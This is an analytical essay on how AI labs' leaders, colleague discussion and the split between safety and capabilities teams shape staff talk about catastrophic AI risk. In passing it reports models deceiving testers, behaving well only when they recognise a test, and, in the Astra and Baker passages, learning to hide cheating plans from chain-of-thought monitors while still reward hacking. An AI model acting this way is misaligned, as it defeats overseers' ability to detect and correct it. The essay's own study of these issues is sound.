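Between 2015 and 2023, OpenAI employees who feared extinction from AI could cite public statements by their chief executive, Sam Altman. In a February 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI was founded, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that some people in the field considered the risks fictitious but that OpenAI would operate as if they were existential. That May, he signed the public statement on extinction risk.

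In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation in The New Yorker, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported. In the version that Tech Brew printed, Altman told them that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff." He added that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

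OpenAI still employed people to test models for misalignment that autumn, so the reply is better evidence about the company's vocabulary than about its staff. An engineer there can presumably report that a model deceived its testers as a fault to fix, but she would sound dated if she called the same result a step toward extinction. This fits French-Owen's impression that staff paid more attention to practical risks than to theoretical ones.

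OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps and correcting faults as they appear, has a similar effect. Under this policy, each release is a way to learn about danger, so a person who objects needs a reason to delay that particular model, not just a general fear of where the series is heading. Leaders also send signals by how they allocate resources. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, and staff who heard the promise could see how little the team received.

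Altman has also shut down discussion directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that when employees raised concerns about the company's work for the Pentagon, he told them that they might approve of a strike on Iran and disapprove of an invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." A company can reasonably refuse its engineers a vote on American foreign policy, but "weigh in" also covers speaking, and employees with quite different worries will have heard it.

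His defense of his changing views deserves some weight. He told The New Yorker that some people want a leader who is sure of what he thinks and never changes, though the field changes extremely quickly. The Decoder contrasts his 2019 warning against releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, with his later decision to give everyone far more capable models for free. If the disaster he expected didn't come, he should have become less worried about models of that kind. But this does little to help an employee who joined in 2023 because OpenAI had promised to treat the risks as existential. She may hold the same opinion today and find it much harder to express.

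The New Yorker's reporters drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, some written by Sutskever and Amodei, who now run rival companies. Evidence from OpenAI's staff is more favorable to the company. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people could disagree openly until the week of the firings, and hundreds of employees signed "Pacing the Frontier." But because the petition calls for international action, an employee could sign it without claiming that OpenAI is wrong to build its models while everyone else does. It seems easy for OpenAI staff to say that the whole industry should slow down together, but hard to say that OpenAI should stop on its own.

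### Anthropic

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he speaks to the whole company every two weeks and tries to avoid the defensive language that companies use in public. At an Axios event in September 2025, he publicly put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. A new Anthropic engineer who privately puts it at 15 percent is more optimistic than her chief executive, so she has no reason to hide her estimate. She would probably find it more awkward to say that the risk is close to zero, because the company tells its staff and customers that this risk is the reason it exists.

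An alarmed company needs to explain why it builds the thing that alarms it. Anthropic's answer, which it repeated in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, is that powerful AI is coming regardless and that developers who care about safety had better be at the frontier. People usually shorten this to "better us than someone worse." The full argument depends on several claims:

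- Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
- How dangerous the result is depends on how careful its developers are.
- A lab needs frontier models of its own to study their dangers and to influence regulators and competitors.
- Anthropic's participation doesn't speed up the other labs enough to cancel these benefits.

The last claim is the hardest to defend, because every strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry and nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic. Any lab can also make the same argument, and at least three of the five exist partly because their founders thought AI was in the wrong hands. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI, and Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, started xAI because he distrusted both OpenAI and Google.

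None of this shows that the argument is an excuse. If the first claim is true, a careful lab that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones. But under this argument, the more dangerous AI looks, the more important it seems that careful people build it, so an employee can say that she is terrified and her colleagues will hear a reason to work harder. To argue that Anthropic should stop, she has to show that one of the four claims is false, not just that AI is dangerous. That is hard for most engineers, who have no special knowledge of how competitors or governments would react.

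Until February 2026 she could also point to a company rule. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its public commitments on handling increasingly dangerous models. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. The fourth-step problem is now part of the policy, since Anthropic will stop only when it is unlikely to lose its lead by doing so.

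Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, defended it publicly. His support is little evidence of what less senior people thought, and no outsider knows how many of them objected. The change made one kind of objection harder. An employee who believed the safeguards were inadequate could once have asked her managers to follow their own policy, but now she has to persuade them that the company is far enough ahead to stop, or that it should stop even if it isn't.

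In job interviews, Anthropic also raises the possibility that it will stop developing AI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee the company has nominated. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. A former employee said the questions are suggested but not fully scripted, which may be why other applicants remember a milder one about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced.

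Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says the company has held culture interviews since its first day, but two former employees told Mills that the interviews did not always include this question. Posts on Blind, an anonymous website for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. A source told Mills that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons, so the interview question may be a response to the wealth the company now offers.

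The question is a good one if candidates answer it honestly. One person wrote on Blind that he had told his interviewer he would not be happy with a stock price of zero and wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. He thought the interviewer disliked this answer. His account is anonymous and he may have misread the interviewer, but candidates who read it will learn what not to say. Some candidates also pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, according to a Bloomberg report that Mills cites, and the founder of a coaching company pointed out that this is little compared with a $200,000 raise. The candidates who most want the money therefore have the most reason to learn to hide it. The question may still put off applicants who would find the conversation absurd, which would make the staff more alike even if many of those hired had exaggerated in their answers.

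At Anthropic, then, staff can easily say that AI could kill everyone and, since Amodei's essay that September on pacing the frontier, that the industry is moving too fast. They can even discuss a future in which the company gives up, but it is much harder for them to say that it should give up this year.

### Google DeepMind

The leaders of Google DeepMind have talked about extinction for longer than almost anyone in the industry. Shane Legg, who co-founded the company, said in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, signed the 2023 statement. Hassabis won't give a probability of catastrophe. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that a number would imply more precision than anyone has, though he called the risk definitely above zero.

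Hassabis and Legg are scientists, and they present the danger as a scientific problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, discusses how to prevent harms severe enough to destroy humanity. A researcher there should find it easy to say that an AI system might escape human control, provided she has an experiment in mind. An employee with a political objection gets less help from this framing, since no experiment can show whether the race between companies is wrong.

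Hassabis has partly agreed with that objection. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. As at OpenAI, the condition lets a leader agree that going slower would be better without changing anything at his own company.

DeepMind also belongs to a corporation with an image to protect. Employees of a company that size generally need permission to speak to journalists, and press officers can grant or refuse it without deciding whether a remark is true. A researcher who called for the AI race to stop on every podcast would probably lose permission to do podcasts long before she lost her job, but she might say the same thing to colleagues without much trouble. This is the least certain of the comparisons, because nearly all of the evidence about DeepMind comes from its leaders and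 from what one would expect of any large company.

### Meta

For years, Yann LeCun, the best-known AI scientist at Meta, ridiculed the fear of an AI takeover that dominates conversation at Anthropic. In 2023 he told the BBC it was "preposterously ridiculous." He also argued that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence. LeCun didn't run Meta, and he encouraged open argument, but a junior researcher who voiced a fear of extinction would have had to contradict a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

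Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, changed direction in the summer of 2025. He set up a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, and said in a public letter that July that superintelligence was in sight. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that many people at Meta would have liked him to stop saying publicly that language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

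In about two years, chief AI scientist LeCun's opinion had gone from being an asset to Meta to being an embarrassment, though no experiment had settled whether he was right. Meta had hired expensive researchers to pursue superintelligence, which he said their methods couldn't reach. This is one man's account of a quarrel, given after he left, but it shows that leaders can make doubt about AI's power as unwelcome as alarm about it. After the change, it was presumably easy for staff to say that superintelligence was close and hard to say that the plan for reaching it wouldn't work. Saying "We should not be building this" would have been difficult under either LeCun, who thought the danger imaginary, or Zuckerberg, who had just staked a fortune on the project.

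### xAI

Musk has made more frightening public statements about AI than most of his competitors. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and he founded xAI the same year. In 2025 he put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. If staff simply copied their leader's stated opinions, xAI's staff would be among the most worried in the industry about AI risk.

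By contrast, one of several employees who left the company in early 2026 told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" there. Another said that Musk wanted the company's chatbot, Grok, to be more unhinged because he regarded safety as censorship. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at his companies and that he didn't want a powerless department meant to reassure outsiders.

He has a point about powerless departments, and a company where every engineer could halt an unsafe release might do well without a safety team. But engineers would need to know that they were welcome to halt it. If the two former employees are right, engineers at xAI would have heard the opposite from Musk himself, and no colleague would have had the time or the duty to make the case for them. Their accounts suggest that xAI staff can more easily say that AI might someday kill everyone than that an upcoming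 Grok release isn't ready. Both spoke anonymously after leaving, though, and the employees who stayed may see it differently.

This makes xAI a useful check on the other comparisons, most of which rely on leaders' public statements. Staff also watch how a leader treats objections that are expensive to act on, such as a call to delay a release, because a chief executive can talk about extinction without losing any money.

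### Whether leaders shape their staff or follow them

Perhaps leaders have much less influence than this suggests. People who fear AI may apply to Anthropic because Amodei fears it too, and people who dislike talk of extinction may prefer OpenAI or Meta. Anthropic's founders already disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take the danger when they left OpenAI, so Amodei didn't have to persuade them. If applicants sort themselves like this, staff will sound like their leader even if he has never changed anyone's mind.

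Leaders may also follow their staff. Lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" two months before Amodei published his essay. He may already have been planning the essay, but a chief executive who sees so many signatures, some from people he can't easily replace, learns what he can now safely say. Altman had even more reason to listen to his staff, who had helped him get his job back in 2023.

The experiments rule out these explanations only for students. Flowers trained the leaders and assigned students to the teams, so the open leaders can't have attracted more talkative people. In a company, selection and influence are hard to separate because the same person is often responsible for both. If Amodei worries about new employees' motives and interviewers then ask about the stock price, his views affect who joins as well as what they say after joining.

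The best natural test would be a sudden change in what a leader says while the staff stay the same. Meta in 2025 comes close, but Zuckerberg hired many new researchers at the same time. Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 would have been a better test, because hardly anyone can have joined or left between the day before and the day after. An anonymous survey on both days could have shown whether employees became less willing to recommend a pause, but if Anthropic ran one, it hasn't published the results.

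The distinction matters to a leader who wants to hear objections. If his staff are silent because they fear him, he can invite criticism and reward those who offer it. But if the company hired only people who agree with him, he will mostly hear views he already holds, even when he invites criticism. An anonymous poll after the meeting would help him find out which problem he has.

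## How discussion among like-minded colleagues moves opinions

Staff at a lab spend far more time talking to one another than listening to their chief executive. Experiments in the 1960s showed that people who already lean the same way often lean further after they talk. Psychologists had expected any small group to settle on the average of its members' opinions, according to *Meta-analysis*, a 2024 paper on research methods. At a lab, such averaging would make opinions milder, because the most frightened engineer and her calm colleagues would hear from one another.

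### From risky shifts to group polarization

James Stoner ran the first of these experiments for his 1961 master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. He asked male graduate students of industrial management how much risk they would accept in various situations, first alone and then in groups. One question asked for the lowest probability of a company proving financially sound that they would accept. Sunstein (2000) reports in *Deliberative Trouble?* that 12 of the 13 groups shifted toward greater risk and the members' private opinions shifted too.

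A follow-up experiment, *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962), used 12 everyday dilemmas and found that people's private decisions after the discussion had moved as far as the groups' decisions. The change was still there two to six weeks later. So discussion can change what people privately think as well as what they say, though the two don't always change together. For example, a lab's release committee could agree on a bolder decision than any member privately favors.

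Psychologists called this result the "risky shift" until they found that groups became more cautious on some questions, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Burglars became more cautious when they discussed a job but bolder when they worked together. In Stoner's data, the students' answers shifted most on questions where they had initially leaned strongly toward risk, and hardly moved where they had started near the middle of the scale.

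In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding from risk to political attitudes by having French students discuss President de Gaulle and the Americans. According to EBSCO, they concluded that opinions are likely to become more extreme when people discuss a topic that matters to them. Most lab employees care a great deal about AI, probably far more than Asch's volunteers cared about the length of a line.

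Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme view after discussion than before it. The name is confusing because researchers also use "polarization" for a group that splits into opposing camps, as *Knowledge through social networks* points out. "Extreme" here means further in the direction the group already leaned, so a team that thinks AI is fairly safe polarizes by becoming surer that it is safe.

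*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met in groups with one another, as did people from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another.

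*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike, so the participants were not just changing what they said in front of their neighbors. However, the experiment was small, and it can't show what a mixed group would have done because nobody from Boulder talked with anybody from Colorado Springs.

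### Persuasive arguments and social comparison

Psychologists have two main explanations for polarization. The first, persuasive-arguments theory, is that people change their minds because of the reasons they hear, and a group that leans one way knows more reasons on that side. For example, there might be five good arguments for releasing a model and five against, and each member of a worried team might know three of the arguments against release but only one in favor. After an hour's discussion, they may all have heard the five arguments against and just two in favor. Everyone would have learned something true, but the team would have a lopsided picture.

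According to social comparison theory, people want to look good to others and to themselves, but they don't know which opinions will achieve this until they hear what others think. An engineer who prides herself on her caution might put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent, learn that her colleagues put it at 20, and raise her own estimate to 25.

Sunstein describes evidence that people who learned one another's positions without discussing them shifted about half as far as people who talked. This seems to support social comparison as the explanation, since nobody had offered an argument, but informational influence could have produced the same shift.

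The two theories make opposite predictions about a group split into two opposed camps. If people mainly want to look good to their own side, discussion should drive the camps apart, but if they respond to arguments, each side should learn reasons it hadn't considered and the gap should shrink. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments on such groups with 455 undergraduates. The gap shrank greatly, though less on more popular topics. Ordinary polarization also occurred, but it was small by comparison.

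Sanders and Baron thought that social comparison gave people the motive to shift their opinions and that arguments made the shift easier. In reply, *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* concluded that arguments were a sufficient explanation. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of published tests found support for both theories, with generally larger effects for persuasive arguments. The 2024 *Meta-analysis* paper still treated the cause as an open question.

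Sunstein mentions another possibility, which nobody had tested directly when he wrote. People may understate their opinions when they are alone, for fear of seeming extreme, and say what they think once others support them. If so, when every engineer at a meeting sounds more alarmed than before, they may have been that alarmed already.

### What averaging can and can't explain

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how people influence one another. In each round of discussion, everyone replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the whole group's opinions, including her own:

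xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the weight she gives to person j's opinion. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

If three engineers put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 10 and 30 percent, and each adopts the average of all three estimates, they all arrive at 15 percent after one round and stay there. If they weight the estimates unequally, they may need many rounds, but they will still approach a single number as long as each engineer influences all the others at least indirectly and gives some weight to her own opinion.

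Real colleagues often go on disagreeing, so Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a term for people's attachment to their original opinions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + (1 − sᵢ)xᵢ(0)

The number sᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how open person i is to influence. If it is 0.5 for all three engineers and they still weight one another equally, they end up closer together, at 10, 12.5 and 22.5 percent, but still disagree.

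No one can finish above 30 percent or below 5 percent in either model, because a weighted average always stays within the range of the numbers being averaged. But averaging can still move the typical opinion toward one end. If all three engineers give half the weight to the one at 30 percent, because she sounds the surest, and a quarter to each of the others, they will settle at about 19 percent instead of 15. Sunstein notes that people with extreme positions tend to be more confident, so unequal weights may well explain some polarization.

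Some groups behave roughly as these models predict. In 1936, Muzafer Sherif had people judge the movement of a point of light together, and their answers settled near the middle. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* points out that his participants, unlike those in the polarization studies, did not discuss their answers to reach agreement.

If people only averaged their opinions, a group could not finish outside the range it started in. Sunstein describes a study of 500 mock juries, with about 3,000 members in total, that frequently set punitive damages as high as the highest figure any member had favored beforehand, or higher. Something besides averaging must have moved them, such as new arguments or the wish to outdo one another. Another possible cause is that people mistake a repeated argument for new evidence. People may also move away from a group they dislike, which an averaging model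 could represent by giving that group's opinions negative weights. But according to *Polarization on Social Media*, it is unclear whether contact with opponents usually drives opinions apart or brings them together.

### Counting one argument five times

An engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. A colleague then makes an argument she hasn't heard before, that a model able to recognize a test might behave well only during tests. She thinks she would be twice as likely to hear an argument this good if catastrophe were coming as if it weren't, so she doubles her odds to 2 to 9. That is a probability of 2/11, or about 18 percent.

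Suppose five colleagues give her this argument during the same month. If she treats each retelling as independent evidence, she doubles her odds five times and reaches 32 to 9, or about 78 percent. But if all five found the argument in the same essay, she has heard one argument five times and should still be at about 18 percent.

Reassurance works the same way. An engineer with the same starting estimate might halve his odds after hearing that the company has caught every serious fault in testing so far.

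| Times counted | An argument that doubles the odds | An argument that halves the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 5% |
| 3 | 47% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 78% | 0.3% |

The two engineers started with the same opinion, and each heard one argument of modest strength. By the end, one thought catastrophe was likely and the other hardly thought about it.

Few people would go from 10 to 78 percent because of one essay, but it is easy to count the same argument more than once, because colleagues rarely say where they got it and each puts it in her own words. Agreement among five colleagues can still be additional evidence if each has tested the argument in her own experiments and would have said so if it had failed. The right answer would then be higher than 18 percent, though still below 78 unless the five were fully independent.

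The closest experimental evidence comes from Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), who varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who repeatedly expressed an opinion came to hold it more extremely, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. The researchers explain this as people talking themselves into stronger opinions, which is a different problem from miscounting how many independent sources support a view. Both problems could easily occur in a lab where staff often discuss AI risk with each other.

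### Chat channels, shared houses and secrecy

How often staff mistake a repeated argument for independent agreement depends partly on how many separate sources they hear from. French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote afterwards that everything there ran on Slack, a workplace chat program, and that he received about ten emails while he worked there. An argument posted in a busy Slack channel can reach hundreds of people in a morning. A colleague who missed the post may hear the argument at lunch from three people who read it, and conclude that all three noticed the danger independently.

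Work and social life also overlap. Some lab employees, especially in safety research, belong to the rationalist community, which grew up around the forum LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason. Others belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. Both groups have long paid attention to catastrophic risk from AI and have many members in and around San Francisco, some of whom share houses.

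These ties could be very close. When Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker associated with effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. An outsider who heard the same worry from a funder and from OpenAI's researchers might have counted it as two independent opinions, though it could have come from one conversation between housemates.

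People in these circles have often read the same things too. Musk publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in August 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog the following February. If an engineer took AI risk more seriously because both men were worried about it, that engineer was relying partly on one book. Both men mentioned the book openly, but the source of an argument is much harder to see after several colleagues have repeated it.

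Friendship probably makes people easier to persuade. Sunstein cites research in which people's opinions shifted more when they saw the other members of their group as friendly, likable and similar to themselves, and in which people dissented less when they had emotional ties to the group. Having a rival group also increased polarization. Housemates who work for the same lab and compete with another lab meet all of these conditions.

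But these communities also have habits that help people notice when they are counting an argument twice. Many rationalists state their beliefs as probabilities and ask one another for the evidence behind them. They also publish long disagreements with people on their own side, such as Greenblatt's criticism of Anthropic's forecast. An engineer in a shared house may hear more serious objections than she would in a suburb where nobody talks about AI.

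Secrecy makes it harder to find such objections outside the company. An engineer worried by a result from an unreleased model can't show it to a skeptical friend at a university who might find a flaw in the experiment. Staff who feel reassured can also reject outside critics' objections as out of date, because those critics have seen only older models. Secrecy limits discussion inside the company as well. French-Owen noted that OpenAI had several Slack workspaces with different permissions. The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni have presumably made staff more careful about whom they consult.

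Discussion at the same lab can therefore make staff more alarmed in one channel and less alarmed in another. Colleagues in a channel about safety tests post each new example of a model that deceived its testers, while those in a channel about product launches post the faults they have fixed and the releases that went well. Every message may be true, but a new employee who reads only one channel will get a skewed and largely repetitive set of arguments.

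Some arguments are also harder to answer than others. In the mock-jury study, even juries that had favored low damages raised them after discussion, apparently because it is hard to argue with someone who wants to send a company a powerful signal. In the safety channel, an engineer who calls a danger exaggerated may sound careless about people's lives. In the launch channel, "Our competitor releases theirs next week" may be just as hard to answer. Nobody has tested whether some arguments have this advantage in lab discussions.

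### What nobody has measured in the labs

No researcher appears to have published measurements of lab employees' risk estimates before and after discussion, or a record of which colleagues their arguments came from. Evidence from other technology companies is also thin. Sunstein cites a 2000 magazine article by Michael Kinsley, a Microsoft employee, about his colleagues' attitudes to the government's lawsuit against the company. Sunstein thought those attitudes could reasonably be read as a case of group polarization, but the article is one employee's account.

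Most of the experiments also involved a single discussion, whereas colleagues talk every day. Sunstein expected repeated meetings to push opinions further each time, but he knew of no study that had tested this. He also found no good explanation of why groups eventually stop shifting.

Discussion with colleagues may not change lab staff's opinions very much, since people who have thought about a question for a long time have usually heard most of the arguments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and successful forecasters debate the risk of extinction for months. At the end, the typical AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the typical forecaster put it at about 0.4 percent. The participants started with different views, unlike most colleagues at a lab, but the result suggests that months of argument can leave opinions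 about AI risk largely unchanged. A safety researcher with ten years' experience may be similarly hard to persuade, while a new graduate who has heard few of the arguments is probably much easier.

OpenAI's annual staff vote on when AGI will arrive is also weak evidence against a strong effect. The Colorado groups became more alike after one exercise, but OpenAI's employees still gave widely different dates in 2020, after more than four years of working on AGI together. The evidence is weak because the vote was about timing rather than danger, and new people joined every year. Results from every year would be more useful because they could show whether employees who stayed had gradually moved closer together.

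A lab could study this cheaply by asking new employees for an anonymous estimate of catastrophic risk in their first week, then again after three months and a year, using a code to match each person's answers. It could also ask which argument had influenced them most and where they first came across it. If most of them named the same essay, the lab would have good reason to treat their agreement as weaker evidence than agreement among people who had formed their views independently.

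## Why safety teams and capabilities teams talk about risk differently

People who post in a lab's safety channel would talk about risk differently from those who post in its launch channel even if colleagues never influenced each other, because the two groups do different jobs. Part of the disagreement about risk inside a lab may therefore come from the division of labor rather than from pressure to agree with colleagues.

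### Two jobs in one company

Suppose a safety researcher and a capabilities engineer both test a new model on 1,000 tasks in which it could deceive the user. It does so three times, compared with twelve for the previous version. They agree about all the numbers, but the engineer is pleased that failures have fallen by three quarters, while the researcher reads the three transcripts and calculates that at this rate the model would deceive people 3,000 times a day if it performed a million such tasks a day.

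Even a perfect score on a set of safety tests doesn't prove that a model is safe. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.3 percent and 1,000 tests, that chance is about 5 percent, so a perfect score is good evidence only against failure rates above roughly 0.3 percent. The evidence is weaker still if the model can recognize a test. A safety researcher can therefore rarely show that she has finished, while a capabilities engineer has finished when the benchmark score goes up and the model ships. As a result, she is likely to keep talking about a risk after he considers it dealt with.

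Safety and capabilities teams often have much the same technical training, but they have probably read different things. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to take some of the same steps, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts knew the least about such concepts. The survey didn't compare lab teams, and people who think the subject is silly have little reason to read about it, so what people read may be as much a result of their opinions as a cause.

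Safety and capabilities teams also compete for compute, the processing time on specialized chips that train and run AI models. A safety researcher with little compute has to experiment on small models. Her warnings about large models then remain theoretical, and a colleague can cite that as a reason to give the chips to someone else. People on both teams who want more compute have some reason to make their own problems sound urgent.

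The people closest to a release face the tightest deadlines. In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the demands on safety kept increasing because the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened, according to WIRED. A safety researcher with two weeks instead of two months may have time to confirm that a fix works but not to find out what went wrong. Someone who studies systems that might exist in 2030 has more time, though product teams may listen to her less.

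Finally, people choose their teams. Those who already fear AI have more reason to apply for safety work, so the two groups would probably disagree about risk even before their jobs influenced them.

### One result from the Astra models

Korbak and colleagues say that the hard-to-monitor models Korbak was studying are in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A monitor, usually a second AI model, reads the first model's chain of thought and flags signs that the first model plans to cheat. Monitorability has dropped when the monitor can catch fewer cases than before.

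Engineers preparing a release treat a drop in a test score as a regression, meaning that something that worked in the last version no longer does. They look for what changed, adjust it and rerun the test. If the score recovers, they consider the bug fixed.

The researcher still has to explain the failure. The model may now be able to do more of its thinking without writing it down, or training may have taught it to leave out the parts that get it into trouble. In the first case, monitoring may become less useful with every new model, and in the second, the company has trained a model to hide things. A recovered score could make her more worried. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning and often went on cheating.

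OpenAI hasn't said how its capabilities staff reacted to the drop in the Astra models, so the engineer here is hypothetical. He isn't careless, because most software faults have ordinary causes, and a company that insisted on fully explaining each one would struggle to release anything. The researcher has to persuade him that this fault is different before she knows what caused it.

### OpenAI's promise to Superalignment

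OpenAI has had the most public trouble with this division. Hao and Warzel, who interviewed ten current and former employees according to Tech Policy Press, reported that the company's alignment team was already frustrated when GPT-4 was released in the spring of 2023. A growing number of the team's members feared existential risk from more advanced models.

That July, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. OpenAI admitted in the announcement that it had no solution, and it promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. Shapira mentioned in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that one member called it the "notkilleveryoneism" team. A group working on ChatGPT subscriptions probably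 wouldn't choose a name like that.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team far less computing power than it had promised, according to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter and that executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews. The team published a study in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

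According to passages from Farrow and Marantz's later New Yorker article in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it received only 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

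The percentages aren't directly comparable. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, whereas The New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's total compute, which presumably kept growing. If the total had grown fivefold, 2 percent of it would equal 10 percent of the original amount. But all of Kahn's sources said the team never got close to 20 percent of the July 2023 amount. One said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so under the last schedule it would have had to provide almost no compute by then.

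Leike told The New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool." If so, it persuaded worried researchers to stay at OpenAI but did not give them the means to investigate their concerns.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman's removal in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another said the problem had existed from the start. The second account is more worrying for other labs because it suggests that a safety team can lose out on compute even without a fight over the company's leadership.

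Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quoted his parting message to colleagues, "Learn to feel the AGI," the same words Sutskever had used for the chant at company gatherings. Leike shared the belief in AGI that the company expected of its staff, but he thought the company wasn't acting on it.

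Altman and Brockman thanked Jan Leike but described a different approach. They wanted to test models closely during development, with less emphasis on theories about how to make future ones safe, and they wrote of a "harmony of safety and capabilities." Engineers would have found this sensible because they could measure the results, but to researchers who expected the worst dangers only in later models, it must have sounded like a decision to stop looking for them.

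### Closures and mergers through 2026

OpenAI has used the idea of harmony ever since. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The company was preparing to list its shares and had other reasons to simplify its structure, but it had been making this argument for two years.

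At the end of that month OpenAI divided up the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that a spokesperson denied this and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts senior people are in charge of separate subjects, so the dispute is mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

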